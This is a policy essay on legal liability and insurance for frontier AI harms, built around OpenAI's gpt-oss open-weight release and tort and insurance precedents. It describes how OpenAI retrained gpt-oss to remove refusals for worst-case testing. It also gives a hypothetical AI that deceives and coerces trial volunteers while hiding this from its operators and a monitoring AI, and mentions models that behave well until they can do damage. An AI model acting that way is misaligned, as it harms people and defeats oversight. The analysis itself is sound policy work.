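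Safety reports outside the filing can also lead to securities claims once investors are buying a company's shares. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly, while the SEC can bring some cases for negligence alone. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

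The money from such suits goes to investors or the government, not to people a model has harmed. Damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares fall, and can't exceed the price at which the company offered them. A company that plainly warns investors its model may be dangerous can also release it and avoid much of this liability.

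## OpenAI's gpt-oss and releases that cannot be recalled

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. No law required OpenAI to decide beforehand whether the release was safe, but it did so under its Preparedness Framework and published its reasons. Much stronger open-weight models exist now, but the release is still a useful example because OpenAI made that decision knowing it could never withdraw the models.

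### How OpenAI decided

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) built the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could and tested it. Developers of open-weight models had often measured risk by how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests, but the researchers objected that determined attackers can retrain a model.

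OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private.

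OpenAI compared the results with its High threshold and with open models that attackers could already get. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had rated below High.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Worse on nearly every internal test, similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
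| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Slightly better on some tests, about equal on others | Not compared |

In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without help. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after retraining.

The comparison with open models depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through the process, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and they were good enough that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance the field. If they had come out a month later, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step.

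### What outside reviewers could check

Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI adopted nine of those. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. The review also left out the possibility of a well-funded company retraining the model for legitimate research and publishing a more dangerous version.

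METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore see that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, but not how far it was below the High threshold. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account and removed a reference to an earlier draft at the company's request.

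Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly little training data, simple tools and mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The determination looks reasonable on this evidence, but the safety margin is unclear.

### How far open models have come

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by July 27. Four days before that deadline, British and American government institutes published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

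In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated in October that another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. That puts it at roughly the level of the best closed models in early spring 2026. OpenAI had begun treating its own best model as High in hacking that February, so GLM-5.3 might well have failed the test that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. Lee (2026) found in a controlled experiment, reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks on a popular browser before users received the update.

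The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed model on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, 177 days behind. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were available.

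### If the determination had been wrong

Suppose that a few months after the release, someone had found a cheap way to bring gpt-oss up to High. These are the remedies for a model on the developer's own servers and for weights that people have already downloaded:

| Remedy | On the developer's servers | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who choose to install it |
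| Access cut-off | Works immediately | Impossible |
| Recall | The developer withdraws the model | Depends on every holder deleting every copy |
| Injunction | Can stop all use | Can stop further publication by anyone the court can reach |
| Fine | Works if the developer broke a rule | The same, but the copies remain |
| Damages | Work if the victim can prove the case | The same, but proof is harder |

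OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. It also gave up the legal right to revoke access by using the Apache 2.0 license, which is perpetual and irrevocable. Unlike a carmaker, OpenAI has no list of owners to contact for a recall. If it publicly asked users to delete a dangerous model, the people most willing to comply would be the least likely to misuse it.

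An order to stop publishing usually comes too late. In 2013 the US State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

OpenAI probably hadn't broken any rule it could have been fined for. Even California's SB 53, which took effect later, would probably not require a transparency report for a model like this. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the law's computing threshold.

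The most effective response might be to strengthen defenses against misuse rather than change the model. Hospitals could fix the security flaws that the model helps attackers find, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly. But the developer's determination doesn't oblige any of them to act, and someone other than the developer pays for the work.

### The lawsuit a victim would bring

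Suppose a criminal retrains an open-weight model and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital can't collect damages from the criminal, so it sues the developer for negligence. Courts have rarely had to decide such cases for AI, and the closest rulings concern other products.

The hospital first has to identify the model. Its own logs may show what the attacker did but not which model helped, and a developer has no record of what happens on someone else's computer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman harmed by the drug DES sue several makers, each liable in proportion to its market share, because she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. A court would probably not extend that rule to AI models. The DES makers all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ, and download counts are weak evidence of which one criminals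 prefer.

The developer would then argue that the criminal had changed its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a molding machine injured a worker after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the alteration, even if it was foreseeable. The defense is harder to use in California product cases, where the change must be so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Removing a model's refusals would hardly meet that test, since OpenAI did it in its own tests of the model.

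The criminal's role is a larger obstacle to liability. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, plaintiffs sued fertilizer makers, arguing that the companies could have made their product harder to turn into explosives. Federal appeals courts rejected both suits, holding that the manufacturers were not responsible for what the bombers did. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where an operator that neglects security remains liable for harm caused by third parties. They conclude that AI companies should stay responsible for misuse of their systems.

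Neither the fertilizer comparison nor the nuclear one fits well. Fertilizer makers hadn't studied how a bomber might use their product, whereas OpenAI simulated an attacker in detail and could hardly call one unforeseeable. A nuclear operator is supposed to keep intruders out, but an open-weight developer deliberately gives everyone access to the model. A court could hold the developer more responsible for that reason, or it could decide that the nuclear comparison doesn't apply.

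The hospital must also show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened without this release. If there is a 60% chance that the criminal would have succeeded with another model, the hospital may recover nothing, but if the chance is 40%, it can recover everything. The hospital could reply that an arsonist is responsible for burning down a house even if another fire would have reached it the next day. SB 1047 would have favored the developer here, because it made an exception for harms to which a model made no material difference.

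The license is a weaker defense, because the hospital never agreed to Apache 2.0's disclaimer of liability. A business that downloaded the model and lost money by using it would have a harder case. Victims with purely financial losses face another difficulty. In 2019, California's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue the gas company for negligence to recover lost income.

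These obstacles multiply. Suppose the hospital has a 30% chance of identifying the model, a 50% chance of overcoming the arguments about modification and crime, and a 50% chance of proving that no other model would have served. Its chance of winning is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%.

In the earlier example of a $2 billion disaster, leaving out a $20 million safeguard exposed the developer to $30 million in expected damages. If the developer has only a 7.5% chance of losing in court, expected damages fall to $2.25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. These probabilities are invented, but under any realistic ones, liability would probably be much weaker for open weights than for a model whose developer keeps logs.

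### Developers out of reach

A victim who overcomes all this may still have no defendant who will pay. Moonshot and Z.ai are based in Beijing, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. American courts have some leverage over foreign companies that want American customers. Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese maker of drywall that corroded wiring in American homes, stayed away from court until 2014, when a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States. It agreed to pay $248 million in 2019, about a decade after the first suits.

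Moonshot sells access to its models at prices in dollars (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it has some American business to lose. A court could also order an American website to stop hosting the weights, but copies hosted abroad would remain.

SB 53's fines don't apply to small developers, who might also have no money to pay damages. Volunteers have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals removed. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train frontier models, but not these volunteers.

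### The case for releasing anyway

The main argument for open release is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what attackers can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024, arguing that critics should compare open models with existing tools such as web search. The test is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already download an equally good one.

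Low marginal risk is less reassuring over a series of releases. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and novices can do serious harm with a model that scores 80. Eight companies in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the one before. Each can truthfully claim to have added little risk, but the eighth model scores 82. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

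OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because it couldn't intervene after publishing the weights. That reasoning seems incomplete, because being unable to intervene is at least as good a reason to be strict about absolute risk.

Open weights also have large benefits. A clinic can run gpt-oss on its own computers and keep patient records private, and the larger model did almost as well as o3 on a test of health questions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses want cheaper models that they control. Publishing the weights also helps developers, because other companies can host the model when the developer lacks computing power, as Moonshot did when it had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 (Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

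The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a leak of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous for general release, would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. His evidence covers only a month or two, and the weights will remain available for years.

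In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of frontier open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change. By July 2026, he worked for OpenAI, which competes with open models, and was warning that a world dominated by them could become "a dystopian hellscape".

Defenders of open weights also fear that liability would end open release in the United States without making anyone safer, because attackers would use Chinese models instead. Raschka's figures partly support this, since a better open model would have been available even if Amazon had never published Ergo. But the best model overall may not be the best at hacking or biology, especially if its developer has deliberately weakened it in those areas. A rule that makes developers pay only when their release made a material difference would also exempt most releases from liability. Its main drawback would be that developers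 couldn't be sure how a court would rule.

### What a one-time determination should show

A developer that can't correct a mistake needs stronger evidence than one that can. Suppose a wrong determination causes $100 million of damage a month, and that each determination has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the developer can withdraw the model after one month, the expected damage is

0.05 × $100 million = $5 million.

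If the weights are public and defenders need 24 months to adapt, it is

0.05 × 24 × $100 million = $120 million.

The chance of error would have to be about 0.2% to bring the second figure down to $5 million. That precision is not achievable, but a developer can instead leave a wide margin by publishing weights only if the worst version it can build stays well below the danger threshold. Outsiders can judge that margin only if they know the threshold, so the developer should disclose it before testing begins.

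The determination should also cover future attackers. Ball estimated that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If that holds for retraining, an attack that costs $5 million on release day would cost $50,000 two years later. By assuming a rich attacker in 2025, OpenAI therefore also covered some poorer attackers in 2027, but not a rich attacker using 2027 methods.

Safeguards should count only if they survive retraining, and refusals don't. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work better, though OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success with stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their small models resisted extensive retraining but could still use dangerous information that someone supplied.

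Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers for 12 days before it published the weights on November 4, 2026. During that kind of period, a developer can still patch or withdraw the model. A law could require a longer period and make developers give independent evaluators the weights at the start, so that the evaluators can try to build the most harmful version themselves while the developer can still cancel publication of the weights.

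## Nuclear plants, oil wells and harms larger than a company can pay for

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the developer and its insurers can pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, treated that limit as one of four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better. Lawmakers have dealt with this limit in oil drilling and nuclear power, where the possible harm exceeded what companies could pay.

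### Four factors

Shavell's factors for choosing between liability and regulation are who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and how much each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when a company understands its risks better than regulators do, because the company can then choose its own precautions. AI developers have that advantage, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports suggest that even a careful developer can't measure catastrophic risk well. Liability may also discourage a company from studying a danger, since its research can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover these risks, and calls liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects. He wants officials or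 neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

The case for regulation over liability is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. This limit hardly matters when a chatbot harms one user, but Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

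The chance that a company will escape a suit is another reason to favor regulation. A victim may not realize that AI was involved in a harm, and one who does must still prove which model caused it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal a woman's bank login.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. That advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have to supervise only the few companies that train the most capable models, and a single disaster could lead to thousands of lawsuits.

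Together the factors favor regulation for catastrophic risks and leave more room for liability for smaller harms. Shavell likewise concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, but he did not think regulation was enough by itself. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that neither tool alone reduces risk as much as it should, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

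### What a company with limited assets will spend

Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how a company behaves when it might cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of a disaster at that level of care, h the harm and A the company's assets. If the company always has to pay for the harm it causes, and cares only about its average costs, it chooses x to minimize

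x + p(x) × min(h, A),

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would want it to minimize

x + p(x) × h.

Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion of harm, its developer has $50 billion in assets, and a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Society gains

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

in expectation from the safeguard, five times its cost. The company gains

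0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion,

so it declines. It can have estimated every probability correctly and still make this choice.

The company would buy the safeguard if it had at least $200 billion to lose. Some developers are worth more than that on paper. Investors valued OpenAI, for example, at $500 billion in October 2025. Shareholders with that much to lose have a reason to take care, so the formula with $50 billion overstates the problem for these companies. But much of that value is expected profits, which victims couldn't collect after a disaster destroyed them. The problem would also return if the harm were larger or the safeguard more expensive. If the safeguard cost $8 billion, it would still be worth buying for society, but the company would need $800 billion at stake before it bought it.

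The liability rule makes a difference as well. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful company escapes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. His model assumes that a careless company pays for any disaster, including one that the safeguard would not have prevented. If victims have to prove that it would have, the difference disappears in this example:

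| Rule | What the company saves by buying the safeguard | Assets at which it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $200 billion |
| Negligence in Shavell's model | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Negligence, if victims must prove that the safeguard would have prevented the disaster | $0.5 billion | $200 billion |

Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose the release would earn the developer $5 billion. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer expects to pay no more than 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. It will release the model even if nobody else benefits.

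### Texas drillers and the bonding rule

Oil and gas companies have to plug their wells when production ends, because unplugged wells can leak methane and pollute groundwater. A small driller may spend its money while the wells are profitable and go bankrupt before it has to plug them.

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to have outside cover for this kind of damage. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions* list the accepted forms as a bond from a registered surety company, a letter of credit or a cash deposit. A surety company pays the state if the driller doesn't meet its obligations, so it has a reason to check the driller before issuing a bond.

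Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study what happened. Drillers had to comply when their licenses came up for renewal, so he could see whether firms left the industry at that point. He could also compare small drillers with large ones, which could already pay for damage and so had little reason to change.

The results fit Shavell's theory well. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows violations of water protection rules in the two years before and the two years after the law. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers did not change meaningfully. The small firms with the worst environmental records left the industry, and many other small firms cut production. Small firms also abandoned fewer wells without plugging them. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.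 Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks the harm from that production may have exceeded its benefits.

The comparison with large drillers makes other explanations less likely, because a change in oil prices or enforcement should have affected them too. It is strong evidence that companies take more risks when they can leave others to pay for the harm, and that requiring them to arrange cover can reduce that risk-taking.

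The requirement didn't solve the whole problem. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, the United States still has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, and plugging one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A Texas company with 100 wells has been able to cover them all with a $250,000 bond. At those prices, plugging them would cost at least $2 million, so the bond would cover at most an eighth of that. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in 2020, and quotes a campaigner who expects taxpayers to pay to plug their wells.

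Companies can also sell their liabilities. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could try to do something similar by putting a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary. A law that required cover would have to apply to the model's new owner too.

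Texas had several advantages that a regulator of AI would lack. Thousands of drillers had records that a surety company could compare, and the cost of plugging a well was roughly known. Large drillers could also pay for the harm they caused, so production could shift to them from smaller companies that couldn't. No AI developer is large enough to pay for a harm of $1 trillion.

Liability can fail to prevent a disaster even when the company is able to pay for it. BP could afford the roughly $65 billion that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost it, but the prospect of such costs had not prevented the well blowout, which killed 11 workers.

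### Nuclear plants and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private companies wouldn't build nuclear plants if an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover more than a fraction of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes and specifies who pays. These are the layers for large commercial reactors, at the sums in force since January 2024:

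| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Shared charge | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or about $15.8 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress has to consider what to do | No fixed sum |

Reactor owners pay the shared charge in yearly installments of at most about $25 million per reactor. The two layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on liability. After a serious release of radiation, the companies give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't need to prove negligence.

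Insurers easily covered the largest American claim so far, paying about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Japanese government has estimated the costs of the Fukushima disaster at more than $150 billion, many times the American cap on liability. Although Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, the operator couldn't pay, and the government had to finance the compensation and take control of the company.

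The shared charge gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, and an industry insurer bases its premiums partly on the results. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, although they would be reluctant to let competitors inspect their models. The pool would also be small, since six developers that each promised $5 billion would have $30 billion, or 3% of a trillion-dollar loss.

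Kierans and colleagues see the cap as an incentive a government could offer to AI developers that accept certification and rigorous safety standards. They acknowledge that the cap doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do. With a cap of $16.3 billion, the $2 billion safeguard in the example would save the developer only $163 million.

Congress could accept that liability under the Price-Anderson Act gave reactor operators a weak incentive to prevent accidents, because reactors also need a license and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants. The Act is therefore a precedent for compensating victims under an approval system, but a poor one for replacing approval with liability.

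Approval also has drawbacks. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, blames strict regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, which has turned out much safer than coal or gas. He also rejects the nuclear model for AI because, he argues, regulators know which rules make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, short of banning it. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the largest disasters themselves.

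That is a good argument against copying Price-Anderson's cap. It is less convincing against approval, because an authority can refuse to approve a model whose developer can't show that it is safe, without first writing rules for how to make it safe.

### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for a true catastrophe, so he proposes imposing punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

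In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, causing $100,000 of damage to each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

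0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk even though it could never pay for the catastrophe.

The $2 billion equals the risk the company imposed on others, but the company pays it only if a near miss happens and someone sues successfully. If the chance of both is 10%, the expected payment is only $200 million. To make the expected payment equal the risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company and bring back the problem the award was supposed to solve.

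Weil admits that the scheme fails if such warning cases are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes, but he sees no strong reason to expect either problem. However, a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious damage would make warning cases unlikely, and this possibility is hard to dismiss because models that recognize tests are difficult to evaluate.

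The legal obstacles are considerable too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that requirement, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will satisfy due process, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional objection and adds that a developer would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix.

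A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators need such estimates too, and have to make them earlier, before a failure has revealed something about the system's dangers. He is right that the jury would know more, but even a rough estimate by a regulator can stop a release, whereas the jury makes its estimate after the company has taken the risk.

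### Strict liability

The law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to these activities. Courts generally require such an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but more than a billion people use AI, so a developer could argue that the activity is now common. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon, because this exempts common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are.

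Van der Merwe and colleagues consider strict liability for AI conceivable, but courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities and usually don't apply it to makers of dangerous objects once the objects have left their possession. The second limit would be a particular problem for people harmed by open-weight models.

Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it encourages developers to invent new precautions. A negligence court asks whether a developer used established safety methods, so a developer gains little from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, every reduction in risk saves the developer money. This is an advantage for harms that developers can pay for. For larger harms, a company still can't pay more than its assets, and Shavell's model suggests that strict liability may give it a weaker incentive than negligence to adopt known precautions.

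### Making executives and investors responsible

Shavell suggested extending liability to others who can influence a company, such as its parent company. Several frontier developers depend on much richer companies for money and computing power. If Amazon or Microsoft could owe damages for a model it had financed, it would have reason to examine the model more closely before release. However, investors can normally lose only what they invest, and changing that could make it harder for developers to raise money, including for safety research.

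Making executives pay damages would add little to the fund for victims, because even a billionaire could pay only a small part of $1 trillion. Shavell noted that prison might deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. In 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people. A jury later convicted Don Blankenship, the mining company's chief executive, of conspiring to violate safety rules, and he spent a year in prison.

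Prosecutors had specific rules to use in that case. A law that punished only knowing falsehoods, like the perjury clause in the first drafts of SB 1047, would not cover an AI executive who signed an optimistic determination and believed it. A duty to investigate, with personal penalties for skipping it, would at least cover an executive who hadn't looked for dangers.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can turn a small chance of a huge loss into a regular premium. In the worked example, an insurer covering the full $1 trillion would have to charge at least $20 billion without the safeguard but only $10 billion with it, so the developer would save money by spending $2 billion on the safeguard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes judgment-proof companies as the standard case in which compulsory insurance can reduce risk.

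Companies rarely buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses that their victims would otherwise bear. A law would therefore have to require it. Weil favors a requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy the model unless it could find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to insure itself.

Under that rule, a private insurer has to agree before the developer can proceed, which makes the system a form of approval with an insurer in place of an agency. Weil concedes it is a hybrid. The insurer would have its own money at stake, but would also lose the premium if it refused.

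Shavell showed that a fully insured company takes the right amount of care if the premium depends on its precautions. If the insurer can't observe them, the company has no reason to take care, and compulsory insurance makes matters worse. He imagined an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If better training for its operators doesn't lower the premium, the utility might stop paying for it, whereas without insurance it would at least risk losing its $200 million in an accident.

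An AI insurer could probably verify that a developer had installed a monitoring system, but it would have more trouble judging how hard the testers had tried to break the model. METR needed unusual access to Anthropic to make such judgments, and still lacked confidence in some of them.

The insurer would also need to price the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that frequent AI disasters have not yet occurred, so insurers have no good way to learn the odds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) is more hopeful because nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from and studied possible causes instead. It recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance, but does not treat these as a substitute for regulation.

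### What insurers were willing to cover

Insurers were retreating from parts of AI risk by late 2025. In November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkley's exclusion was broad enough to apply to almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard liability forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

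The insurers mainly feared many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a faulty AI agent that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Insurers depend on spreading risk across policyholders, which doesn't work if one model's flaw affects thousands of them on the same day.

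In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that businesses suffer when their AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combined cover for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These products suit small losses, such as when a chatbot promises a customer the wrong refund, but provide far too little cover for a catastrophe.

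Developers' own insurance cover was also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. At the end of 2024, all US property and casualty insurers combined held about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses from every policy they had sold. A law that required full cover for a disaster of that size would therefore ban the model in practice.

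### The government as last insurer

A government can cover losses that private insurers can't. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. That program has a limit of $100 billion a year.

If the government simply promised to pay for AI disasters, developers would have even less reason to prevent them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes compulsory cover, for which each developer would pay a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk in surveys that reward honest answers. The government would spend the fees on safety research.

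The fee would work like a tax on risk. In the example, the fee would be $20 billion without the safeguard and $10 billion with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard without being ordered to. The developer might also decide the model wasn't worth releasing.

An estimate that is too low could remove the developer's financial reason to add the safeguard. If the experts put the risk at 0.2% instead of 2%, the fee would be $2 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer only $1 billion, less than the safeguard costs. The developers' experts would have a reason to argue for low figures, whatever the survey method. Still, the proposal has one major advantage over liability. The developer pays before the disaster, so it can't avoid the bill by going bankrupt afterward.

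### The dispute over what should come first

Weil wrote his defense of tort law in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued three months earlier that liability can supplement regulation but can't replace it, and who would choose regulation if forced to pick one. Besides companies' limited assets, they cited slow courts, judges' reluctance to impose enormous damages, and harms such as election interference that rarely give anyone a good legal claim.

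They did see advantages in tort law. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule risks damages on top of any fine, which helps when officials have trouble detecting violations.

Weil answered that legislatures could settle the liability rules in advance, so developers wouldn't have to wait for years of litigation to learn what they might owe. He also conceded that some harms need other tools, because even good liability rules may not reach foreign developers, and an AI company may be unable to protect its models from a hostile government's hackers, however much it fears a lawsuit.

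The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want legislation, and Weil's insurance requirement would keep an uninsurable model off the market. They differ mainly over whether the law should rely more on a price on risk or on a direct rule. For catastrophic harm, a direct rule seems safer, because any price on risk depends on estimates of rare events that nobody can yet make reliably. A rule depends on such estimates too, but it can include a wide margin for error.

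### The value of waiting

Damages put a price on harm. They put none on the chance to learn more before taking a step that nobody can reverse.

Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and will bring society $20 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will cause a net loss of $100 billion. Publishing now has an expected value of

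0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = $8 billion.

That passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose six more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost a tenth of the benefits. The developer would then publish only a safe model, and the expected value would be

0.9 × $18 billion = $16.2 billion.

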